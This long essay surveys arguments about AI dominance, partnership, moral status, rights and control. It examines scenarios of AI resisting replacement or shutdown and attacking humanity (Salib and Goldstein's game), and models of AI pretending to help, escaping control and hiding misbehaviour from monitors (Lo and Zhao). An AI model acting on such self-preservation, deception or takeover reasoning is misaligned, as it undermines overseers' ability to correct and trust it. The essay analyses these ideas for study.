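LeCun and Zador's essay *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), in Scientific American, argues that intelligence, like horns, helps an animal win contests but doesn't give it the desire to dominate. LeCun and Zador suggest that people confuse intelligence with this desire because intelligence was key to social dominance among humans' violent primate ancestors. If people had evolved from elephants or orangutans, they might associate intelligence with cooperation instead. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the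 males often fight for dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador infer that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Intelligence alone does not seem to explain why animals compete for rank. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, but they differ in how much they compete for rank. Female African savannah elephants form hierarchies, based largely on age, but presumably not because they are much more intelligent than Asian elephants. Hens and wasps also have ranks, without much intelligence.

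LeCun and Zador are right to separate intelligence from the drive to dominate. But their conclusion that an AI would not want to take over the world doesn't follow, because an agent without that drive might still want power as a means to its other goals.

### Where the fear comes from

Critics of thinking about AI in terms of dominance tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The claims are that people fear AI because they are competitive primates, that they want to remain dominant for the same reason, and that rank makes no sense between species.

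The philosopher Stephen Cave suggests a more recent origin for the fear: the idea that more intelligent people are entitled to rule. *Intelligence: A History* (2017) traces this idea to Plato and Aristotle. Aristotle held that some people lacked the capacity to deliberate and were therefore slaves by nature. Later Europeans used similar reasoning to justify colonial rule and the rule of men over women, and in the twentieth century American officials used intelligence tests to decide whom to sterilise. Cave thinks it unsurprising that people with this history dread a more intelligent machine, since by the same reasoning it would be entitled to rule them.

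If Cave is right, the fear is partly a product of culture, and people could unlearn it. His history also helps to answer anyone who thinks a superintelligence would deserve to rule, since intelligence never gave anyone the right to rule. But the theory of natural slavery only gave colonists an excuse. Their ships and guns made them dangerous, and a machine could likewise be dangerous without any right to rule.

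A fear can be justified whatever its origin. People may learn to fear snakes easily because snakes killed some of their ancestors, and some snakes really are venomous. The origin of a belief matters when the person would have held the belief whether or not it was true. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines one pill that makes people believe Napoleon won at Waterloo and another that makes them believe he lost. A man who discovers that he took the second pill has lost his reason to believe that Napoleon lost, but he hasn't learned that Napoleon won, so he should look it up.

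By this test, a vague feeling that intelligent machines will dominate people is poor evidence. People can have that feeling about a robot in a film, and even infants expect a large block to prevail over a small one. But the arguments of Good, Russell and the Singularity Institute do not rest on that feeling. The institute's warning, for example, was about scarce resources.

If an engineer with a lifelong fear of heights declares a bridge unsafe, her fear might be a reason to check her calculations, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Similarly, the critics still have to find the mistake in the argument about resources, which they can't do by explaining where fear comes from.

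The same reasoning applies to people who are not afraid. If humans evolved to trust those who seem skilled, they may trust a capable AI system more than they should. They may also overlook a danger that doesn't look like a rival, such as an AI system running in a faceless data centre. When Thomsen and colleagues removed the blocks' faces and the conflict between them, the infants no longer cared which block gave way.

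### Wanting to rule and refusing a ruler

The wish to remain dominant is harder to test in this way, because a wish isn't true or false. Parents' love for their children also evolved, and few people think less of it for that. Still, learning where a wish comes from can change how much someone cares about it. A man who realised he wanted a promotion only to outrank his brother might decide he didn't want it.

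Agüera y Arcas thinks the servility of chatbots, which praise their users and apologise constantly, reflects people's wish to be "top dog". He notes that Google's Gemini often tells him he is absolutely right, though he makes many more errors than it does. A simpler explanation is that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate answers highly when they agree with them. This training could make a chatbot flatter its users even if nobody wanted to rule over it.

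The demand for human control could also come from either a wish to rule or a wish not to be ruled. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm built a theory of human politics on the second wish. Chimpanzees and gorillas have marked hierarchies, as do kingdoms and states, but in many bands of nomadic foragers nobody could give orders to anybody else. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm argued that this was because, although foragers still wanted to dominate, the rest of the band joined together to hold down anyone who tried. He wrote that egalitarian behaviour "arises from dislike of being dominated", in a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*.

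According to Zeng and colleagues, when a modern forager bullies others, or merely gives orders or takes too much food, the community responds first with criticism and ridicule, then by driving him out, and in extreme cases by killing him. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari deliberately belittled a successful hunter's kill so that he wouldn't think of himself as a chief. Language let people plot against a bully, and poisoned arrows made attacking him much less dangerous. People could also leave for another band.

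Not all foragers lived like this. Morgan and colleagues point to signs of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast, and to unequal influence even within fairly egalitarian groups. But Boehm's theory can survive these exceptions, and it suggests that people who insist on controlling AI may want an off switch for the same reason that foragers want to be able to get rid of a bully, without wanting to dominate anyone. Altman and Brockman appeal to freedom at least partly for this reason. If the dislike of having a master is also part of human nature, as Boehm thought, then nobody can dismiss the wish to control AI just by pointing to the evolution of dominance.

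However, the comparison with foragers doesn't settle what people may do to AI. A band restrains one of its own members, who still has a say in its decisions and gets a share of the meat. An AI system with moral status would have no say and no comparable share if people kept it permanently under their control, and the coalition might seem to it much like a despot.

The foragers' method may also no longer work. Freestone argues in *The perennial alignment problem* that ordinary people have restrained their rulers only when the rulers needed or feared them. He cites Michael Ross's finding that oil-producing states are 50% more likely to have autocratic rulers, and explains that rulers with oil don't need their people's labour. East Germany's secret police employed one citizen in 63 as an informant, which eventually became too expensive. AI could do much of that work at far lower cost.

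Freestone worries mainly about human rulers who have AI at their disposal. The dominance frame does fit here, because people are primates who compete for rank. LeCun and Zador themselves accept that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a world war under human command, which would not require the robots to care who won.

### Rank between species

Animals of different species can form dominance hierarchies, so the claim that rank makes no sense between species is false as a general statement about animals. Leighton, Drury and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliarity generates costly aggression in interspecific avian dominance hierarchies*, analysed 88,988 interactions that volunteers had reported from bird feeders across North America, and found that the species formed a stable hierarchy. Species that often shared a habitat clashed less than their numbers would predict, and when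 they did clash, the same species won more consistently. They had apparently learned when to give way, much as hens do. *Effects of supplementary feeding on interspecific dominance hierarchies in garden birds* describes a similar hierarchy among ten British species, with the heavier birds generally on top. *Dominance and food availability alter avian space use at army ant swarms* found that, among birds feeding around these swarms in tropical forests, the largest species was dominant to all the others.

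A narrower version of the claim survives. Leighton and colleagues found that two species were more likely to clash if they ate the same food, foraged in similar ways and were similar in size. Rank seems to arise between species when they repeatedly want the same things in the same places. Farmers and wheat do not, so it sounds strange to ask which dominates the other.

Whether people and AI would compete in this way depends on what AI systems come to want or own. At present, if a town and a data centre need the same electricity, the residents are competing with a company. If AI systems had their own money and bid for electricity, land and ships, a shipping firm might learn to withdraw whenever a particular AI bid against it, because every earlier attempt had been expensive and had failed. The firm would then defer to the AI as a low-ranking hen defers to a higher-ranking one, even though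 the AI had no interest in status.

### Power without rank

Birds of very different sizes clashed less often than would be expected from their numbers. People and a superintelligence might likewise rarely clash if the gap between them were large enough. This would not necessarily be good for people, because an agent can have great power over others without competing with them for rank.

In *Three Notions of "Power"*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes several kinds of power. His example of dominance is Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys had to make a show of submission to him, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought. His rank therefore gave him little bargaining power, the ability to get things from others in trade. Kevin Systrom had a lot of bargaining power when Facebook bought Instagram, the company he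 had co-founded, for $1 billion in 2012, but he had very few people to command because the company had only 13 employees.

Wentworth's last example is Benjamin Jesty, a dairy farmer who protected his wife and children from smallpox in 1774 by infecting them with cowpox, a much milder disease. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year, because neither his rank nor his wealth could get him a protection that hardly anyone knew about. In this one matter, Jesty had the power to get what he wanted because he understood something that the king's doctors did not.

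Wentworth suspects that people who hear of AI "taking over the world" imagine a display of dominance, with the machines at the top of a hierarchy. He thinks a very capable AI would have little use for dominance, which he regards as a simple way for not very clever animals to avoid fights. He expects it would rely on trade and know-how instead.

One commenter replied that dominance is about credible threats. The commenter argued that it would remain crucial however intelligent the agents were, because law, taxes and defence all depend on threats. Wentworth answered that a society may need someone to enforce its rules without needing a whole hierarchy beneath the enforcer.

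Wentworth may well be right that a craving for rank is unique to animals. But the reason for yielding in the Hawk-Dove game applies to any agent that would lose more by fighting than by giving way, whatever its ancestry. An AI that didn't care about rank could still find threats useful, and people would still have reason to give in to them.

A capable enough agent may not need threats either. The gorillas in the gorilla problem lost their forests to people who did not want to outrank them. A person buying a mobile phone in London probably knew nothing about the miners in eastern Congo who dug up coltan, an ore used in phones, and hunted gorillas for food.

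*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, is meant to reassure readers, but it gives more evidence that harm doesn't require rivalry. The researchers argue that relations between species form a web with no top or bottom, and that battles for dominance don't drive species to extinction. They argue that one species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. Their example is plants in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, which changed the atmosphere as they spread and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species.

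Richards and colleagues use the plants to show that superior intelligence does not decide such events. But the plants also had no desire to dominate anything, so the absence of that desire does not protect against such events.

Richards and colleagues' better argument is that none of the three routes is open to current AI. People supply AI systems with energy, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would see that it needed people and try to preserve them. They accept that this could change if machines took over the whole chain of production, from mining and shipping to building power plants and chip factories. A superintelligent AI might then decide that people were superfluous. But they expect such automation to take a long time, and they say people could intervene at each major step towards it.

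This is a reasonable basis for thinking that people have time, but it holds only while the machines need people, as does Butler's reason for expecting kindness from them. Some checkpoints would also be easier to use than others. A government could refuse to connect AI to its nuclear weapons, and most people would support the refusal. Stopping a mining company from automating one more mine would be much harder, since the step would look small and the company would have an obvious reason to take it.

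## The view that humans and AI should deal with each other as partners

Supporters of partnership want people to settle terms with AI that both could live with, while each still needs the other. Agüera y Arcas already describes people and AI as living in a kind of symbiosis. Farmers and wheat do too, but partners also have claims on each other, such as the claim that a promise be kept. Some supporters think AI systems may come to deserve such claims, while others think that granting them would make people safer. The moral argument applies only to machines that can be wronged, while the practical argument applies to any machine that pursues goals and responds to incentives, whether or not it feels anything.

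### Self-control and control of other people

Most writers on the control problem assume that more control over AI is better. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, points out that although people admire self-control, they think it wrong for one person to control another completely. His "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over an AI system is clearly good.

Whether people should control an AI system depends partly on whether it counts as an extension of the person who controls it. A gambler who sets her phone to block betting sites controls the software in order to control herself, and nobody would object. A robot that looks and behaves like a person is a different matter. When Elon Musk presented the Tesla Bot in 2021, he said people would be able to overpower and outrun it. That is reassuring about safety, but Nyholm thinks complete control over a humanlike robot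 would at least represent something bad, namely complete control over a human being. Keeping control of such robots might therefore be wrong, or at least distasteful, but losing it might be unsafe. He recommends not giving robots a human form unless there is a strong reason to.

Appearance seems a poor guide, though. Shop assistants undress mannequins without degrading anyone, and a system that could suffer might run in a data centre and have no face.

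The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied that people want considerable control, not complete control, even over another person. A jealous husband may want to decide what his wife wears and whom she meets, but not how often she blinks. Considerable control is often innocent, as when a teacher stops a pupil from smoking in class or the head of a research project insists that her team meet its goals. The role also limits the control, so an employer may inspect an accountant's work but may not tell him how to worship. Vacek concluded that anyone who objects to controlling humanlike robots must explain why it resembles the jealous husband's behaviour more than the employer's.

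An accountant agrees to his job, gets paid, has time to himself after work and can resign, and these facts do much to make his employer's control acceptable. An AI system's owner, by contrast, decides how all of the system's time is used. This difference matters only if the system has moral status, since nobody objects to an owner having the same control over a dishwasher.

Nobody knows how to establish whether an AI system has moral status. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, holds that machines simulate responses without suffering, and that no system yet shows evidence of consciousness. The historian Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, is less sure. He asks whether a network of some 90 billion units, each set off by electrical and chemical signals, could think, and then reveals that the network is the reader's brain. This is a good reply to the claim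 that a mechanism can't have a mind, but it isn't evidence that a chatbot has one.

A mistake about whether an AI system has feelings could be serious. If people treat a system that has feelings as a tool, they may wrong it on a huge scale, since a company can run millions of copies. People may also hesitate to switch off a dangerous system if they wrongly believe it has feelings.

### Building a willing servant

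Perhaps designers could avoid the problem by building machines that want to serve. Steve Petersen argued in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) that this could be permissible even if the machines were full persons. A life of laundry would satisfy a robot that loved doing laundry. The robot would not have chosen this love, but people didn't choose their basic desires either. Drugging a man into loving laundry would override his wishes, but designers would not be overriding the robot's, because it had none before they built it.

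In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that a machine can justly complain about the terms on which it was made, even though it owes its makers its existence. They imagined a couple who have a child only on condition that they may painlessly kill him when he is nine. The boy gets nine happy years that he would not otherwise have had, but killing him would still be monstrous. Schwitzgebel and Garza thought that people might even owe more to the machines they make than to human strangers, as parents owe more to their own children.

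In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza considered machines that consent, such as a conscious space probe designed to want to die diving into the sun for science. The probe goes cheerfully, but only because its makers gave it too low an opinion of its own worth. Schwitzgebel and Garza held that a machine with human-level moral status should be able to appreciate its own value and should be free to explore values that its makers don't share.

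Petersen's argument is convincing for the laundry robot, whose odd taste does it little harm, but much less so for the probe, because the wish that makes the probe useful also leads to its destruction. A firefighter may also give her life, but she understands what she is giving up.

The dispute also affects LeCun's plan to have engineers build submission into machines and Hinton's plan to make AI care more about people than about itself. If the machines had moral status, Schwitzgebel and Garza would probably say that both men wanted to build something like the probe. This objection is especially awkward for Hinton because he thinks AI is already conscious. But a superintelligence with real freedom to form its own values might turn against people, so respecting that freedom could make it more dangerous.

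Joanna Bryson would rather not create the conflict. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that because people decide what robots are like, they should build only robots they owe nothing to. For example, owners should be able to back up a robot's memory, so that nobody in a burning house has to choose between saving the robot and saving a person. She later regretted the word "slaves", because people can't hear it without thinking of human slavery.

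Despite her paper's title, Bryson agrees with Schwitzgebel and Garza that designers should avoid making machines whose moral status is unclear. The advice is sensible but may be impossible to follow. Nobody knows what makes a brain conscious, and developers don't fully understand what their training of AI systems produces, so they could build a conscious machine by accident and sell it as an ordinary product.

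### Who answers for the machine

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News.

Chesterman explains how this could happen. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. If a driverless car with this status killed a pedestrian, its manufacturer could tell the family to claim damages from the car, which would have no assets to pay them.

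But the law can protect something without making it responsible for what it does. Many countries forbid cruelty to dogs and also make an owner pay if his dog bites someone. New Zealand has given legal personality to the Whanganui River, and human guardians speak for it. A law against tormenting or needlessly deleting AI systems could leave their makers fully liable for any harm the systems cause. The pope's warning therefore applies mainly to proposals under which an AI would act in its own name, with its own money. Even then, a legislature could make the manufacturer pay any damages the car couldn't cover.

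Chesterman thinks that states should not make AI systems legal persons today. But if a machine ever showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability, he thinks personhood could become a framework for different kinds of intelligence to live together peacefully.

### Kin

In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite ask how people might include AI in a circle of relationships that already contains animals, rivers and stones. They come from several Indigenous peoples of North America and the Pacific, and they draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought. Pechawis explains that the Plains Cree language divides things into animate and inanimate, but that neither is better and a thing can change category. A toy is inanimate until a child plays with it. On this view, people can owe something to a machine because of how they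 live with it, even if they never learn whether it is conscious.

Treating AI as kin could let people start behaving decently before anyone solves the problem of consciousness. It is less helpful when obligations conflict. Someone deciding whether to shut down a dangerous system needs to know how much the system's claims weigh against a person's, and kinship alone doesn't settle that. The company selling a chatbot may also have wanted lonely users to become attached to it.

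Degroot likewise wants alignment to go both ways, so that people also adapt to the needs of intelligent machines. He sees disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism in exploiting such capable machines, and he would like alignment to help them understand what, "perhaps who", they are. Chesterman objects to such comparisons because they risk trivialising the achievement of human rights. The victims of colonialism were certainly people, whereas it is disputed whether an AI is someone who can be exploited.

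Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, thinks people will have to negotiate with AI whatever they owe it. Morris argues that intelligent systems of every kind, from single cells to economies, tend to resist outside control, so beyond some level of intelligence people can no longer impose alignment and must bargain for it. The evidence is fairly weak, since most of the examples are living things that evolved to preserve themselves. But if bargaining does become necessary, each side will need something to offer and something to lose, and AI systems currently have neither under the law.

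### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this makes people less safe. They consider AI systems that have goals people don't want, can plan strategically, and are moderately powerful. Such a system has some chance of defeating human control, but trying would be risky for it.

The law treats an AI system as property, so the company that owns it can delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to the company than a replacement with 80% overlap. The company therefore has a strong reason to replace the system, and the system has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once replaced. If it resisted, the police and perhaps the army would support the company. The system would then have a reason to disable everyone who might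 help the company, and people would have a reason to act first.

They model this as a game in which people and AIs each choose whether to attack the other side or leave it alone. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, so for people it includes deleting AIs and controlling them completely.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
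| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Whatever people do, the AIs do better by attacking. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

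Only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking a peaceful opponent gains more than peace, that it is better to attack than to be attacked, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. They acknowledge that a different game might fit the situation. If a surprise attack would gain an AI less than peace, for example because people could retaliate strongly, the AI would have no reason to attack a peaceful humanity.

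Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to delete them if possible. A law against deletion looks more promising. Salib and Goldstein test one that would still let people make AIs work almost entirely for human goals, but would require people to treat them well enough that an obedient AI gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting. People would get 3,500 from exploiting the AIs, more than the 3,000 from leaving them alone, so the arrangement is stable.

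This stability is strange, because people are safe only while they keep exploiting the AIs. It is also fragile. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves to maintain peace, and 3,999 isn't enough for both. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since treating them better always leaves people with less and people could repeal the law.

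### Trade and its enforcement

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. A person might offer an AI computing time to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer. Both would gain from such bargains, and an attack would end them, so peace would become more valuable with every bargain. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so courts could deter them with fines.

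If trade added 3,000 to what each side gets from peace in the table, peace would be worth 6,000, and an AI that expected people to stay peaceful would do better to trade than to attack for 5,000. But an AI that expected an attack would still do better to fight for 1,000 than to wait and get nothing. On these figures, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side also has to expect the other to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein think law could help with this by giving both sides the same idea of what to expect.

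The proposal relies on ordinary legal enforcement. Salib and Goldstein assume that lawyers, judges, police and even soldiers will normally uphold the law, and that changing it is slow and difficult. They propose that courts enforce only small bargains, not a contract in which people and AIs promise not to destroy each other, because if either side broke that contract, nobody would be left to sue. Still, a judge would have to rule for an AI against a human company that had cheated it, and the company would have to pay. When an AI cheated a person, the court would need to find property to seize.

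Contracts are hard to enforce when one party is stronger than the court. Philip II of Spain defaulted on his debts four times in the sixteenth century, and no court could make him pay. His bankers still lent to him again, and he generally settled with them because he needed the next loan. So contracts can survive without a court to enforce them, as long as the stronger party expects to need the weaker one again.

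Salib and Goldstein also have to explain who would grant these rights. AI companies own their systems and would be giving up valuable property. Voters might object too, since an AI that never sleeps and can copy itself could become very rich. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs might use their wealth to gain power, but argue that wherever the rights made a difference, they would on balance reduce the danger.

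### Helping people as insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the financial economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao use a model of natural selection to ask whether machines would be kind to people simply because they need them, as Butler supposed in 1863. The model requires only that some kinds of AI spread faster than others. The AI systems don't have to bargain or even understand that they depend on people.

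In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage is a family of AI copies that share a way of behaving. In each cycle of training and deployment, "aligned" copies spend a fraction *c* of their resources on a service to people, while "self-directed" copies use all of theirs to produce more copies. Helping puts a lineage at a disadvantage because every lineage benefits from a healthier or richer humanity, including those that did nothing for it.

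Shared failures can make it worthwhile for AI to help people. Copies of one model depend on the same weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable them all. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Suppose that such a failure happens with probability *p* in each cycle, and that a lineage of copies then needs people to restore it. If people restore only the copies that helped them, a lineage in which no copy helped dies out at the first failure, however fast it had been growing.

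A lineage often grows fastest in the long run when only some of its copies help people. If a fifth of them help, and each uses 10% of its resources to do so, the lineage loses only 2% of its growth in a normal cycle, and people restore part of it after every failure. The helpful copies insure the lineage against failure, even if none of them intends to.

People will not always recognise which copies helped. Lo and Zhao write *s* for the accuracy of their targeting, so that people restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. They also allow for lineages that can partly repair themselves. If *k* is a lineage's capacity for self-repair divided by people's capacity to restore it, the share of helpful copies that natural selection favours is:

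p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is the value lost because people restore some copies that did nothing for them, and the third is the value lost because the lineage can repair itself.

### Where the incentive runs out

Suppose a shared failure happens in one cycle out of fifty and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. If people target perfectly and the lineage can't repair itself, natural selection favours a lineage in which 20% of copies help people. If people target correctly 95% of the time, the share falls to about 15%. If the lineage can also do a tenth as much repair as people can, the share falls to about 4%.

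With these numbers, selection no longer favours any help for people if targeting accuracy is about 85.5% or lower, even when the lineage can't repair itself at all. The same happens once the lineage's capacity for self-repair reaches about 20% of what people can provide, even if people target perfectly. A lineage could therefore depend on people for most of its repairs and still gain nothing by helping them.

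Rewards in normal times work much better than rescue. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps if the extra reward for helping at least makes up for the resources a copy gives up by helping. If accuracy is 95% and helping takes 10% of a copy's normal resources, people need to offer a reward of only about 11% of those resources. This supports Salib and Goldstein's emphasis on trade, although in Lo and Zhao's model people give the rewards without a contract.

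It is hard to support only the AI systems that deserve it, because someone has to check which ones those are. The people who check spend their own time and effort, while everyone shares the benefit. If people who don't check benefit just as much, natural selection among humans eliminates the checkers. This is probably too pessimistic, because people have other ways to deal with free riders. Governments, for example, pay food inspectors out of taxes.

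Even when selection favours some help, that help may not be enough to keep the human population from declining. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of illustrative values for their model, and the helpful share was high enough for human survival in only 2.4% of them. When they added a reward worth 20% of a copy's normal resources, this rose to 36.4%. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, since nobody knows the true values.

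People have some protection if AI depends on them for all its repairs. A shrinking human population makes fewer repairs, so the AI population collapses over the next few failures and people recover. If AI can repair itself without people, the outcome may depend on luck. In 52% of 1,000 simulated runs with the same starting conditions, the share of helpful AI rose high enough to keep the human population growing. Early failures helped because they slowed the growth of AI while people were still building up their capacity to repair it.

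### Penalties and what follows them

People currently have a more direct method than rewards, because they decide which AI systems to deploy and copy. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that reduces the number of copies of any system people judge to be self-directed. They then add systems that only pretend to help and systems that spread outside human control. In their example, pretending uses 15% of a system's resources, escaping uses 20% and actually helping uses 10%, and people misjudge one system in ten.

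When the penalty removes 10% of a condemned system's copies, self-directed systems still grow fastest. At 30%, genuinely helpful systems do. At 90%, systems that only pretend to help overtake them, because people sometimes condemn a helpful system by mistake, and it then loses 90% of its copies. Helpful systems reach 81.9% of the maximum growth at that level, while the pretenders, which people never condemn, reach 85%. Genuinely helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%, so people who respond to every scare with harsher penalties may end up with machines that are better at looking obedient.

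This result depends on pretending being easy and judges being fallible. If judges never made mistakes, a harsh penalty would never hurt a helpful system. But Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it.

Alignment achieved through control may also fade once control ends. Suppose that helping puts a system at a 5% disadvantage in each AI cycle, that a human generation spans 50 cycles, and that people no longer favour helpful systems. If shared failures are rare, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems then falls to about 8% of its starting value within one generation. The decline can be much slower if people keep restoring helpful systems preferentially. In three simulated cases, the share of helpful behaviour still averaged at least 87% over the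 first generation, so people living then might well think they had solved the problem, even though the share was on course to fall to between 20% and 48%.

The model leaves out the fact that, for now, companies choose which systems to copy and care about revenue as well as how a system behaves after a failure. Lo and Zhao also assume that each copy acts independently. If all the copies in a lineage acted together, the lineage could not protect itself by mixing behaviours, and selection would usually favour either full help or none. The model also leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence would foresee all this and behave well until it could repair itself.

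### When one side no longer needs the other

A lineage in Lo and Zhao's model can also put resources into repairing itself. Selection favours helping people as long as getting protection from them takes fewer resources than self-repair. Once self-repair takes fewer, the helpful share drops abruptly to zero, even if people are as generous and careful as before. A growing AI population can have a similar effect without any new technology, because the same human capacity for repair has to serve more copies.

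Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal isn't meant for systems that could reliably overpower humanity, since such systems might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. But they think AI may reach that stage later than many expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either design 1,000 drugs or inspect ten bridges, while a person can design one drug or inspect five bridges. The AI is better at both, but it could design 100 drugs in the time it takes to inspect one bridge, so it gains by paying a person to inspect bridges.

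This argument shows that trade could benefit both sides, but not that people could live on what they earned from it. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still work, but tractors and lorries had made their work worth less than the hay they ate. AI can also copy itself, so if running another copy cost less than a bridge inspector's food, it would have no reason to hire the inspector. Unlike horses, people can own things, and they could live on rent from land and machines, but they would then depend on the AIs to keep respecting their property.

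People have treated each other in much the same way. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White described how the French and the Algonquian peoples around the Great Lakes traded, intermarried and worked out shared customs for settling murders. Each side needed the other and could not simply force it to obey. The arrangement outlasted French rule, but it broke down after the War of 1812, when Americans no longer needed the Algonquians as allies or trading partners. The Americans took most of the land within a few decades, often under treaties.

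A partnership can outlast mutual need only if the stronger side accepts that it owes the weaker side something even when the weaker side is no longer useful. People accept this to some extent. Companies pay pensions to workers who will never work for them again, partly because the law requires it and partly because most people think it would be shameful not to. But pensioners can vote, and the people who pay them expect to grow old too. A superintelligence would have neither of these reasons to provide for humans, so they would have to rely on it thinking that they mattered.

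## What being in control requires

People who depend on a machine's goodwill may get most of what they want even if they have no control over the machine. Whether they have lost anything important depends on what "control" means, and supporters of command often use the word differently from those who think command is impossible. Altman and Brockman want people to keep control of the future, which concerns what happens to people. Aguirre is concerned with control of the machines themselves, and lists five powers that people would need over a superintelligence, such as being able to change its goals and shut it down.

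Neither kind of control guarantees the other. A government might have all five of Aguirre's powers over every AI system in the country, and O'Shei's programmer could still lose her job.

### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that writers on the loss of control rarely explain what control people had in the first place. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not "a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. The commuter on the train has control in this sense. A farmer with a good harvest lacks it if he can't cook, because he will still go hungry.

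People control an outcome only if they can bring it about reliably and it depends on what they do. A lottery player may win, but she isn't in control of becoming rich because she can't win reliably. The sun rises reliably, but nobody controls it because it would rise whatever anyone did. Likewise, people fed by a benevolent superintelligence would be in control of dinner only if it cooked what they ordered, not if it ignored their requests.

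Chin and colleagues set four requirements for being in control, which apply to a person, a company or a country. One of their examples, a delivery company, can illustrate all four. Suppose the company promises to deliver every parcel the next day.

The company must be able to set goals and change them. If snow closes a mountain road, the company can no longer reach the village beyond it by tomorrow. The manager can send the parcels by train or tell customers to expect them on Thursday, giving up the small goal of delivering on time to protect the larger goal of keeping the customers. If the manager keeps sending vans up the road, the company may lose the vans as well as the customers.

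Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Someone has to find out that the road is closed, work out what to do and reach the drivers before they set off. A failure or delay at any step is enough to break the loop. Wiener worried about delay in controlling fast machines.

The company must have enough different responses to handle the problems it meets. This requirement is called requisite variety. If the company can only wait, it will cope with a traffic jam but not a strike.

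Finally, the goals of the people and machines that work for it must fit its own, though they don't have to be the same. A driver can spend his evenings learning the guitar without affecting the company. But if the company pays a bonus for each barcode scanned at the right address, he can scan a parcel there, collect the bonus and keep the parcel. Similarly, staff at the bank Wells Fargo who were under pressure to sell customers more accounts opened fake ones.

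There is a trade-off between variety and alignment. A driver who may choose her own route can avoid a flood, but she can also spend the afternoon at the beach. Strict rules about her route would prevent both. Chin and colleagues conclude that a company usually can't maximize both variety and alignment. The same is true of anyone who uses an AI system for its ability to do things they would not have thought of.

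Suppose the company now hands its routing to an AI that nobody in the office can follow. The managers have lost control over the choice of routes. They can still be in control of deliveries, as long as they notice when parcels go missing, can change what they promise customers, and have another way to plan routes if the AI fails. Losing control of a machine is much less serious for people who have kept a fallback. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Chin and colleagues write that enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably still have got the passengers to New York, though late and cold.

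### Ashby's law

Ross Ashby gave requisite variety an exact form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a dispatcher at the delivery company faces 12 kinds of trouble and has three responses: wait, reroute or hire another van. In the simplest case, each response leads to a different outcome for each kind of trouble. If she always waits, for example, each kind of trouble produces a different delay.

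Any one outcome can then occur at most once under each of her three responses, so at most three of the 12 troubles can end in it. The 12 troubles must therefore lead to at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, however cleverly she chooses. To bring about the same outcome every time, she would need at least 12 responses.

In general, *r* disturbances met by *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes. Ashby also wrote this with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

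variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

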